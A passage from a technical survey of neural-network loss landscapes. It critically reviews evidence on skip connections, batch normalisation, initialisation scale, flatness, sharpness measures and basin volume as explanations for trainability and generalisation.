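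Li and colleagues suggest how the roughness could stop training. A network with standard random starting weights has a loss below about 2.5, close to the 2.3 from guessing among ten classes. In the smooth landscapes, the nearly convex region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In the chaotic ones, the region ends at a lower loss, so training probably starts outside it, where the gradients are uninformative. In support, they report that they could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, even with very small steps.

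This explanation infers where the weights are from how high the loss is. But the starting weights almost certainly do not lie on a random plane through the final weights, so the plots do not show the loss around the starting point. Plotting the loss there and at intervals along the training path would test the explanation directly.

### Newer measurements on ResNet-20 and BERT

Later researchers replaced the visual comparison with numbers. In the ResNet-20 experiment by Xie and colleagues, average accuracy was 92% with skip connections and 90% without. The merge tree of the landscape they show for the network with skip connections had one minimum and no saddles.

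Chen and colleagues' *Landscaper* study also found a much higher SMAD for ResNet-20 without skip connections, but the scores varied widely (mean 0.0057, spread 0.0098). If there were four runs, one score of about 0.0228 and three near zero would give almost exactly those figures, so a single unusual run could account for the whole difference.

ResNet-20 is also a weak test of the argument, because Li and colleagues found that skip connections made almost no visible difference at 20 layers. Chen and colleagues took it as established that skip connections smooth the landscape, and counted the lower SMAD as a sign that their score works. The same result can't also be independent evidence for the smoothing.

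Networks with a high SMAD are not always hard to train, either. Chen and colleagues overtrained a classifier on 1,000 images, and its SMAD was more than twice that of their well-trained classifier. It got all of its training images right, probably because 1,000 images are easy to memorise, while the well-trained classifier got 98.6% of its own right.

Chen and colleagues used copies of BERT from five training runs, at five stages between the start and step 2,000,000. In the one run they describe in detail, SMAD fell while the curvature rose, and they interpret the fall as a sign of successful optimisation.

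Even if the coarse grid did not cause the fall, the fall does not show that smoothness made training easier. The model's design and task stayed the same, so the two measurements describe two places on essentially the same surface, and training moved the model to the smoother one. To find out whether the smoothness then helped, the researchers would need to check whether the runs, out of the five, that reached a smooth region earlier also reduced their loss faster afterwards.

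### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts the average of each unit's outputs over a batch of examples, divides by their spread, and then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the method in 2015, argued that it reduces internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs as the earlier layers train.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They added random noise after every normalisation layer and changed its average and spread at each step, which made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one, but the same amount of noise stopped a network without normalisation from training at all. Stable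 inputs are therefore not the main reason that batch normalisation helps.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother. At many steps while training a VGG image classifier, they moved along the gradient and measured how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less with normalisation than without it. These measurements are better evidence than a plot of the loss around the finished network, because they were taken along the path that training follows.

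Some of the smoothing follows from the arithmetic. Adding the same amount to all of a unit's outputs in a batch does not change the normalised values, and neither does stretching them all in proportion. The loss therefore has no slope in those two directions. Santurkar and colleagues prove that

new squared slope ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (old squared slope − shift part − stretch part)

where σ is the spread of the unit's outputs and γ is the learned scale. Suppose a batch has four examples, the slopes of the loss in the unit's four outputs are 3, 1, −1 and 1, and the normalised outputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The old squared slope is 12, and the shift and stretch parts are 4 each. If γ equals σ, the new squared slope is at most 4, so the slope falls from about 3.5 to 2.

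If γ is larger than σ, the first factor has the opposite effect and can cancel the gain. The theorem also describes the loss as a function of one layer's outputs, whereas training changes the weights. For the weights, the paper proves only a bound on the worst case over all inputs up to a given size.

Cohen and colleagues dispute the measurements. They had seen the sharpness settle at the stability limit, 2 divided by the step size, in networks with batch normalisation too. They then trained an image classifier on 5,000 images, with and without normalisation, and tracked what Santurkar and colleagues call effective smoothness, the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance along the downhill direction. A lower value means a smoother surface. In both networks the value began near zero, jumped to the stability limit, and stayed there.

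The normalised network still trained faster at every step size. Lower curvature along the path can't explain this in this experiment, because the curvature was the same.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in the original paper by Santurkar and colleagues, who trained VGG with a step size of 0.1. The effective smoothness was around 20, or 2 divided by 0.1, both with and without normalisation. Santurkar and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two in a 25-layer network that only multiplies its input by matrices, but they measured over a distance 30 times as long as the training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement over one actual step, the difference disappeared.

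The landscape beyond the next step matters for taking larger steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that the smoothness measured at 30 times the step distance might explain why normalised networks tolerate larger step sizes. Smoothness could help in this way, but that would not explain the faster training at equal step sizes. Their comparison used the whole training set at each step, whereas the VGG experiment used batches of 128 images, so the conclusion may not apply exactly to ordinary training.

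The benefit has other possible explanations. Santurkar and colleagues found that several other ways of normalising a layer's outputs worked about as well. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the faster training to normalisation letting the length and direction of a weight vector be adjusted separately. This could help even if the loss surface were no smoother.

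### The scale of the starting weights

Training may also be easy because it starts in a favourable place. Standard methods draw the starting weights at random from a normal distribution, and in a large network the length of the whole weight vector is almost the same for every draw. If a network has a million weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, that length is 10, give or take about 0.007. The starting points therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

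Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, measured the curvature of the loss at random points at different distances from the origin. They divided the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues by the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 10 when there are 100 eigenvalues all equal to 1, and zero when half of them are −1 instead. The measure was unusually high within a range of distances they call the Goldilocks zone, which contains the standard starting points for training.

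At the standard starting distance, the measure was about 6. By the paper's formulas, this puts the average curvature in a random direction about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so almost every random direction curves upwards. But only slightly more than half of the eigenvalues are positive, so the surface still curves downwards in many directions.

Much of the upward curvature comes from the way the loss grows with the size of the weights. Near the origin, a classifier with ten classes gives each class about the same probability, and the loss is flat at 2.3. Farther out, the network makes confident mistakes, and the loss grows as a power of the distance, with the number of layers as the exponent. A step sideways from any point, at right angles to the line from the origin, ends slightly farther out, where the loss is higher on average. This makes every point look a little like the bottom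 of a valley, even where there is no valley.

To test whether the zone matters for training, Fort and Scherlis allowed the weights to move only within random low-dimensional planes. Accuracy was good when the plane crossed the zone and dropped sharply when it lay farther out. They also found what they describe as a hint that, in ordinary training on images of handwritten digits, networks reach a given accuracy sooner when they start at points with higher curvature measures or lower loss.

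In *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024) showed that the length of the weights does not define the Goldilocks zone, because a starting point of any length can be in it. They studied networks with L layers in which multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α to the power L. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. Dividing the output by eight before converting it into probabilities restores the original predictions and the original value of the curvature measure. With a step size four times as large, the doubled network then follows the same training path as the original.

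According to Vysogorets and colleagues, the network's confidence matters instead. The strong upward curvature disappears if the network is almost certain of every answer or if its outputs barely respond to changes in the weights.

They also trained networks from inside and outside the zone for 20,000 steps, using the whole training set. LeNet-5, a small image classifier, was in the zone with 1 to 18 times its standard starting weights, but above 1.8 times it never did better than guessing, whatever the step size. A fully connected network with 1,000 times its starting weights, far outside the zone, learned its training data perfectly, though its test accuracy was about ten points lower than usual. Networks that started with very small weights often grew into the zone and trained normally.

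High curvature at the start is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for successful training, at least in these networks. Fort and Scherlis used Adam, while Vysogorets and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### The straight line from start to solution

Another common check is to plot the loss along the straight line between the starting and trained weights. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe found in 2015 that the loss fell steadily along this line for networks trained on handwritten digits, and concluded that such tasks are relatively easy to optimise. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) calls this pattern monotonic linear interpolation and measures departures from it by the largest rise in loss between any point on the line and a later one.

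A quadratic bowl shows why a steady fall in loss does not imply easy training. Along the straight line from any starting point to the minimum, the loss is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so halfway along it is a quarter of its starting value. This is true however uneven the curvature is, even in the bowl with curvatures of 10,000 and 1, where gradient descent is extremely slow. Drawing the line also requires knowing where the minimum is, which is unknown during training.

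In modern networks, the loss along the straight line from the initial to the final weights often stays at the level of guessing until close to the solution. This long plateau does not mean that training was hard. Suppose a ten-layer network starts with tiny weights and ends with an output of 10 for the correct class and 0 for the nine others. Halfway along the line, every weight is half its final size, so the output for the correct class is 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.01. The loss there is 2.29, almost the same as the 2.30 at the start, but 90% of the way along it is 0.24. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves for a simplified model that the loss has a plateau of this kind followed by a steady fall.

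Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in many ways and recorded, for each, the test accuracy and the shape of the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones.

| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs | steady fall | higher |
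| Remove batch normalisation | steady fall | lower |
| Constant step size of 0.01 | plateau | higher |
| Other constant step sizes | steady fall | lower |
| Stronger penalty on large weights | plateau | lower |

The shape of the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights did not predict test accuracy. Most of these results concern test accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about trainability than about generalisation, but one experiment also measured training speed. In some networks trained without a penalty on large weights, the loss rose along the line. Vlaar and Frankle restarted training from the weights at the top of the rise. The loss there was higher than at the original random start, yet the networks trained faster and ended with better test accuracy. Those weights lie partway towards a trained network, so they may already contain something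 useful.

How the loss changes along the line also depends on the training method. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard saw the loss fall steadily in their physics-informed networks, but they note that changing the optimiser and the step size can break this pattern. The line ends where training stops, so a different optimiser produces a different line across the same surface.

### Gradient size and conditioning

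Skip connections might also help by keeping gradients from shrinking. The gradient for an early layer passes backwards through all the later layers, and each one multiplies it by some factor. If each of 50 layers reduces it to 80% of its size, only about 0.0014% is left at the first layer. A skip connection adds 1 to the factor, so if the layers it bypasses contribute 0.02, the factor is 1.02 and the gradient grows about 2.7-fold over 50 such connections.

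*ResNet* (2025) removed the skip connections from an 18-layer network without changing its depth. The gradients in the early layers became very small, and the network learned more slowly. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) argues that a network's outputs respond exponentially less to its weights as depth increases, and that skip connections slow this decay. According to its theory, this keeps the loss falling as the gradient shrinks, even in very deep networks.

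Very small gradients would make the surface flat in the early layers' weights, not rough. When Li and colleagues cut the starting step size tenfold for a 56-layer network, the final training loss fell by a factor of eight. This suggests that small gradients were not the main problem there, because smaller steps should make training worse if the gradients are already too small. Smaller steps help if the surface is too steep for the original steps, which could come from roughness or poor conditioning. Li and colleagues' plots are also consistent with poor conditioning, since the contours around this solution were stretched.

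Giving each layer its own step size, without changing the loss surface, would help separate these explanations. This would compensate for small gradients in the early layers and for differences in curvature between layers, but it would not remove bumps. If a deep network without skip connections then trained as well as one with them, roughness would not be the main obstacle. If it still trained worse, roughness or uneven curvature within layers would be the more likely cause. Another test is to add bumps to the loss of a network that trains easily, keeping its average slopes the same, and measure how much longer training takes.

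*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) studies a classifier with a single input and one hidden layer, and looks for the smallest weights that classify the training examples correctly. Adding a skip connection that contributes a straight-line function of the input does not change the functions that the best solutions compute. But it makes every point that satisfies the standard conditions for a constrained minimum globally optimal, so training can no longer settle at a poor solution of that kind. The benefit must therefore come from the shape of the problem rather than from better solutions being available. The result does not show how quickly training reaches the solution, and a network with one hidden layer does not have the difficulties that come with depth.

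## Whether basin shape predicts performance on new data

The flatness hypothesis is that a network at a flat minimum will do better on new data than a network at a sharp one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed it in 1997. The usual argument for it now has three steps, each of which can fail separately: flat solutions take fewer bits to describe, noise in training makes the network more likely to reach them, and solutions with short descriptions do well on new data.

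### Why flat solutions have short descriptions

Weights need only enough precision to keep the loss low. If the loss may rise by at most 0.01, the position along a direction with a curvature of 2 can be off by up to 0.1, and storing a position between −10 and 10 that precisely takes about 6.6 bits. Along a direction with a curvature of 100, the position can be off by only 0.014, and storing it takes about 9.5 bits.

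Short descriptions matter because there are few of them. Only 2ᵏ descriptions have k bits, so if k is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck. If researchers fix the code before they see the data, then with 95% confidence

test error − training error ≤ √((k ln 2 + 3) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a description of 1,000 bits limits the gap to 8 percentage points, and one of 10,000 bits limits it to 26 points. For the 1.65 million weights of the Inception classifier, even one bit per weight gives more than 300 points, which is no limit at all. Flatness therefore has to remove nearly all of the bits before this argument guarantees anything.

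Takeishi (2026) points out in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required a minimum to be equally flat for each weight. Trained networks usually have a few very steep directions and many nearly flat ones, so their minima may not meet this condition.

Another reason to expect flat minima to generalise is the margin, the distance between the training examples and a classifier's boundaries. If small shifts in the weights move the boundaries without changing the classifier's answer on any training example, no training example lies close to a boundary. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) give both this argument and the one about bits in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, but their experiments count against the hypothesis.

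### Whether training noise favours flat solutions

The best-known evidence linking sharper minima to worse performance on new data comes from Keskar and colleagues, who in 2017 compared training with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing a tenth of the training data. The large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy.

Huang and Deng explain how random errors in the gradient could make training favour flat basins. These errors are larger in steeper directions, so they push the weights out of sharp basins more readily than out of flat ones. Huang and Deng add that this preference can reverse for some kinds of label noise.

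Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, tested a related assumption by comparing the variance of the gradient noise for each weight with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to that weight. The two matched almost perfectly in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Fisher information is an average of squared gradients. Once the average gradient is small and the network predicts its labels confidently, the two quantities are nearly the same by definition.

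The noise from small batches may also have little effect on accuracy. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, trained three small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits, with and without small batches. Small batches raised test accuracy from 97.75% to 98.52% in one network, from 96.89% to 98.41% in another, and hardly at all in the third. The same kinds of network also have solutions that fit the training data perfectly but do no better than guessing on new images. Noise can't be the main reason that training avoids these solutions, because training without noise avoids them too.

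### The PAC-Bayes version

PAC-Bayes bounds turn the argument about bits into a guarantee without requiring anyone to write down a code. They apply to a cloud of networks, made by adding random noise to the trained weights. Before seeing the data, the researcher also chooses a reference cloud, often centred on the starting weights. Apart from small logarithmic terms, the bound says that, with probability 1 − δ,

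average test error ≤ average training error + √((K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Both averages are over the cloud around the trained network. K measures how much that cloud differs from the reference cloud. K grows if the trained network's cloud is much narrower or if its centre is far from the reference cloud's centre.

A wide cloud keeps K small, but around a sharp minimum it also contains networks with high training error. Suppose a network with 1,000 weights fits 50,000 training examples perfectly, the reference cloud has a spread of 1 in each weight, and the distance between the centres is negligible. If the training error rises quadratically with a curvature of 0.01 in every direction, the cloud that gives the lowest bound on test error has a spread of about 0.06, and that bound is about 0.17. With a curvature of 0.0001, the best spread is about 0.9 and the bound is about 0.05.

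The bound guarantees that a flat minimum near the reference cloud will do fairly well on new data, but a sharp minimum whose bound is too loose to be useful may do just as well. The bound also applies to the average network in the cloud, which differs slightly from the network people use.

### One function, many sharpnesses

On the two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

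Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that a sharp minimum need not generalise badly. In networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the weights can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. Every solution that generalises well therefore has arbitrarily sharp copies that generalise equally well.

Such lopsided copies may be rare in practice. Wu, Zhu and E reply that training starts from small weights and stays near them, where a large curvature does tell solutions apart. They support this with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. For the two-weight network, with a constant that can be added to the hidden unit's input, it becomes

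2(ab)² ≤ a⁴ + b⁴

The left side measures how strongly the output responds to the input, which is the paper's measure of complexity. The a² on the right side is the curvature of the loss with respect to the added constant. At (1, 1) both sides are 2. At (10, 0.1) the left side is still 2, but the right side is about 10,000. Small weights and a small curvature therefore guarantee a simple function, but when they are large the function may be simple or complex.

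The reply also does not help for comparing networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues found, for example, that weight decay could make the network that performed better on new data look sharper.

### Measures that survive rescaling

One remedy is adaptive sharpness, which measures sharpness by shifting each weight in proportion to its size, as filter normalisation does for whole filters. On the two-weight surface, the largest curvature for these shifts is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the false difference disappears.

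*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) instead treats all the settings related by such a rescaling as a single point. For the two-weight network, each point is identified by the product c = ab, and the loss is ½(c − 1)², whose curvature at the minimum is 1. Miyagawa calls the sum of the curvatures on this reduced surface quotient flatness, although a lower value means a flatter surface.

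He then proves a series of results for networks that fit their training data perfectly under squared error. If training with batch size B and step size η is stable at a solution, meaning that small displacements do not grow on average, the sum of the curvatures there is at most 2B/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20 for a batch of one example and 2,560 for a batch of 128, so it is much looser for large batches.

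A network's first layer multiplies the input by weights, so changing those weights slightly has much the same effect as changing the input slightly. If the output barely responds to small changes in the first-layer weights, it also barely responds to small changes in the input, unless the weights are large or the inputs are close to zero. A low sum of curvatures therefore means that the output changes smoothly between nearby inputs.

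The last step works only if new examples lie close to training examples. If the output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and a new example is within 0.1 of a training example, the two outputs differ by at most 0.2. This bound is useful when the inputs have few dimensions. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 with a grid of points 0.1 apart takes about ten billion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, although real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space.

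Ahmed and colleagues divide the Hessian by the Fisher information matrix and add up the eigenvalues of the result. In theory, rescaling the weights does not change this sum. Their practical estimate uses only the matrices' diagonals and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so rescaling can change it slightly. They report that the estimate tracked test accuracy better than the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

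Their account has two problems. With squared error, the Fisher matrix on the training inputs equals the Hessian at any perfect fit, so their measure would only count the curved directions and could hardly separate good solutions from bad ones. They use cross-entropy, where the two matrices differ by a term that depends on the remaining errors, so any useful signal has to come from that term. Their PAC-Bayes bound is also misprinted or wrong. According to the text, the bound is lower for flatter minima, but the formula has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises.

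These measures remove false differences between copies of the same function. Whether the remaining differences predict test performance is a question for experiments.

### Correlations across many networks

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test in 2020. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional image classifiers, varying settings such as batch size, learning rate, width and depth, and checked how well more than 40 measures predicted the gap between training and test performance. Measures based on sharpness were among the best, while several based on the size of the weights failed to predict it.

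Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a less favourable result in 2023. They measured adaptive sharpness in more modern networks, including transformers trained on ImageNet, the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation, but it did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes helped generalisation and sometimes hurt it. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

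The two results are compatible if sharpness mostly reflects how a network was trained. Cohen and colleagues found that changing the step size alone can change the sharpness of the same network from about 12 to over 2,000. If the settings that lower sharpness also happen to improve test accuracy in one collection of networks, low sharpness will correlate with high accuracy there, but the correlation can vanish or reverse in another collection. Yang and colleagues found a smaller example of the same problem, in which flat solutions separated by barriers could do worse than sharper ones.

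*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) gives similar evidence. It trained four small networks on handwritten digits with stochastic gradient descent and with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature. Each optimiser started from 75 random settings, and the study kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. In three of the four networks, the loss barriers were lower for stochastic gradient descent than for L-BFGS along the best paths the study found between pairs of solutions.

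The study concludes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds flatter solutions that generalise better, but the researchers measured barriers and the spread of the weights, not curvature. When they stopped training at the lowest test loss, SGD and L-BFGS had comparable test losses, although the barriers still differed. L-BFGS did worse on new data only when it went on to fit the training data much more closely, a result that overfitting explains without flatness.

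### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the most direct attempt to use the hypothesis that flatter minima generalise better. At each step it moves the weights a short distance uphill, to roughly the nearby point with the highest loss, and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood instead of the loss at one point. SAM has improved test accuracy in many image classifiers.

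This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers change the training on purpose. However, SAM changes the whole path of training, so the improvement may not come from the lower sharpness. On the two-weight surface, SAM can lower the sharpness without any benefit, because what the network computes barely changes. Like noisy training, it pushes weights near the curve of minima towards a = b. With the step size and uphill distance both set to 0.1, a² − b² halves within about 350 steps. For weights that start near (4, 0.25), the sharpness falls from 16 to about 2.

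*Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for a direction that lowers an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. Training along this direction gave solutions as flat as SAM's. The formula works only for two-class classifiers with one hidden layer, but it shows how the data and weights together determine the direction toward a flatter minimum, which SAM finds only numerically.

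Takeishi uses SAM to test the link between flatness and simplicity in a different way. He studies models that combine a scientific equation, such as the equation for a damped pendulum, with a neural network that corrects its errors. A flexible network can fit the data whatever constants the equation has, so a good fit does not reveal the true constants. Takeishi applies SAM's uphill step only to the network's weights, so that training favours constants that leave the network a simple correction to learn. He reports that this helps to recover the true constants, which supports the idea that flat solutions are simpler. However, he notes that correct constants do not always give the best predictions.

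### SMAD and new data

*Landscaper*, by Chen and colleagues, proposes that networks with lower scores on its smoothness measure, SMAD, should generalise better. The first test uses three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | SMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 98.6% | 87.9% | 10.7 | 0.130 |
| Undertrained | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 | 0.234 |
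| Overtrained | 100% | 55.3% | 44.7 | 0.294 |

The best network has the lowest SMAD, but the overtrained network has a higher SMAD than the undertrained one even though it gets more test images right. SMAD doesn't follow the gap either, since the undertrained network has the smallest gap and the middle SMAD. With three networks, a meaningless score would be lowest for the best one a third of the time. The networks also differ in number of training images, training time and weight penalties, any of which could change the landscape.

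The second test compares how well two networks, SchNet and DimeNet++, predict ten properties of molecules. SMAD was not significantly related to which network did better, but the difference in the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) had a rank correlation of −0.77 with the difference in performance.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less curved landscapes go with more accurate predictions, but their own figures suggest the opposite. Across the properties, the difference in trace between SchNet and DimeNet++ has a correlation of −0.77 with the difference in error, so the network with the larger trace tended to have the smaller error. For the dipole moment, for example, SchNet has a trace of 281 and an error of 0.02, while DimeNet++ has a trace of 8 and an error of 0.03. Half of the 20 traces are negative, so those networks had not stopped at minima, and calling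 them flat or sharp makes little sense.

The most encouraging result comes from six versions of a network that predicts which product a catalysed reaction will favour. Chen and colleagues measured each version's SMAD on published reactions and compared it with the version's error on new experiments. The rank correlation was 0.93, and the version with the lowest SMAD tied with one other for the lowest error.

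The ordinary error on the literature reactions predicts the error on the new experiments almost as well, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, calculated from the study's rounded figures. Chen and colleagues also report that adding SMAD to a formula based on the ordinary error cut the typical mistake in predicting the new error from 0.135 to 0.020 when they left out one network at a time. But guessing the average error of the other five networks would give a typical mistake of only about 0.04, because all six errors lie between 0.50 and 0.59. SMAD may still add something, but Chen and colleagues advise caution with such a small sample.

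### The basin-volume argument

Flatness might instead matter because it affects which solution training reaches. Many solutions fit the training data but fail on new data, yet training almost never ends at one of them. Wu, Zhu and E argue that this is because good solutions have much larger basins, where a solution's basin is the set of starting points from which training would reach it. Random starting weights therefore almost always fall into a good basin. On this view, training finds good solutions mainly because of the shape of the landscape, and the optimiser has little effect.

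To produce solutions that generalise badly, researchers trained small networks on 512 correctly labelled handwritten digits together with other digits that had wrong labels. Varying the number of mislabelled digits gave networks that all classified the 512 images correctly, but whose test accuracy ranged from good to near chance. The bad solutions had much larger Hessian eigenvalues, which suggests smaller basins. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights, trained on 10,000 photographs. Among solutions that generalised about equally well, however, the eigenvalues were of little use for identifying the better ones.

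Volume differs from flatness in that it depends on the product of the widths in all directions. In a network with 1,000 weights, a basin that is 1% narrower in every direction has only about 0.004% of the volume. The difference in width would be invisible in a plot and would barely change the largest eigenvalue. Volume also adds up across basins, so training can end in a small basin if there are enough similar ones. In this example, training would be about as likely to end in one of 23,000 narrower basins as in the wide one.

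### Measuring volume

Ronny Huang and colleagues (2019) estimated basin volumes by walking from a solution in random directions until the loss passed a threshold. If r is the distance to the edge and n the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away contributes about 21,000 times as much, so the sampled direction with the largest r determines nearly the whole estimate. The estimate also includes only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without the loss passing the threshold.

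Rescaling affects volume less than it affects sharpness. On the two-weight surface, straight lines can reach the same area from (1, 1) as from (10, 0.1), because stretching one weight offsets shrinking the other. The effects cancel only if the two layers have the same number of weights. If one layer has 1,100 weights and the next has 100, multiplying the weights in one by 1.01 and dividing those in the other by 1.01 changes the volume about 21,000-fold, unless the researcher scales the directions to compensate.

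The full low-loss region can even have infinite volume, because the curve ab = 1 never ends. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), by Scherlis and Belrose, avoids this by using the probability that a randomly initialised network falls in the region, which is always finite. The paper also defines a region by how similarly its networks behave, which is more relevant to performance on new data than a limit on the training loss.

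### Sharp minima that do better

Wu, Zhu and E produced bad solutions by fitting extra data with wrong labels. Fan and colleagues asked what happens when the extra data have correct labels. They trained networks on different fractions of the same data, such as 1%, 10% and 100% of the 60,000 MNIST digits. For every solution, they then measured the volume of the surrounding region where the loss on the smallest training set stays below 0.1.

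On that landscape, the network trained on the small set had the largest basin and generalised very badly. The networks trained on more data also fitted the small set, but their basins were much smaller and they did far better on test images. Fan and colleagues found this for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained most of their networks with a variant of Adam, and the results were similar with stochastic gradient descent and SAM.

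In the two experiments, wrong labels and correct labels both shrank the basin, because both made the weights satisfy extra conditions. Sharpness on a small training set therefore seems to reflect how much the network has fitted beyond that set, but it can't show whether the extra information was correct.

This is a strong objection to the flatness hypothesis as a general rule, but a weaker version may still hold. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size, larger volumes were associated with better test accuracy, as in the work of Keskar and colleagues. Flatness can therefore help rank the solutions that training reaches from the same data, even though there are much better and sharper solutions that training never reaches.

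Basin volume explains why training misses solutions that generalise poorly. As the training set grows, nearly all basins shrink, but those of the poor solutions shrink faster, until the good ones are the largest left. This explanation did not always hold in spiral classification and modular arithmetic, where the solutions that training found sometimes had smaller basins than the solutions from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could together have more volume than a few larger ones, which would reconcile these results with the hypothesis but is hard to check.

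### Random search as a test

If basin volume decides where training ends, networks found by drawing weights at random until they fit the training data should generalise about as well as trained ones. Chiang and colleagues reported this result in 2022. In 2024, however, Peleg and Hein reported experiments in which the random networks did worse, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of starting weights and the way the loss was normalised.

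The test works only for tiny problems. Fitting 32 two-class examples by coin-flipping would take about four billion tries, and each further example would double that number. In 2026, Entao Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation to estimate, for much larger training sets, the volume of weights at each level of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume belonged to networks that did at least as well on new data as carefully trained ones. In one example, this advantage disappeared in very wide networks.

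In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that training set size explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, on 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothes. With such weights, volume is the number of networks.

They estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate for each combination. The walk always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, but only sometimes accepts a move to one with a higher estimate. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions.

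Networks that fit every training image were concentrated around one test accuracy, so random search would almost certainly find a network with about that accuracy. Gradient-based training did better, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of training images grew. The optimiser's bias therefore matters when there is little data, but the landscape seems to account for most of the result when there is more. The largest training set had only 600 images, so we can only guess that the trend continues at the sizes people use in practice.

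Pakman and colleagues do not think volume is the basic explanation. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so if the right answer is simple, the networks that compute it fill a large volume. If one random draw in a million computes the right function, random search needs about a million draws to find it, and a few hundred examples are enough to eliminate nearly all the bad candidates among them. Pakman and colleagues add that which regions generalise depends on the new data as well as the training set. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception on random labels, its landscape still had regions of perfect fit, some presumably much larger than others, but no network in those regions could have predicted the labels of new images.
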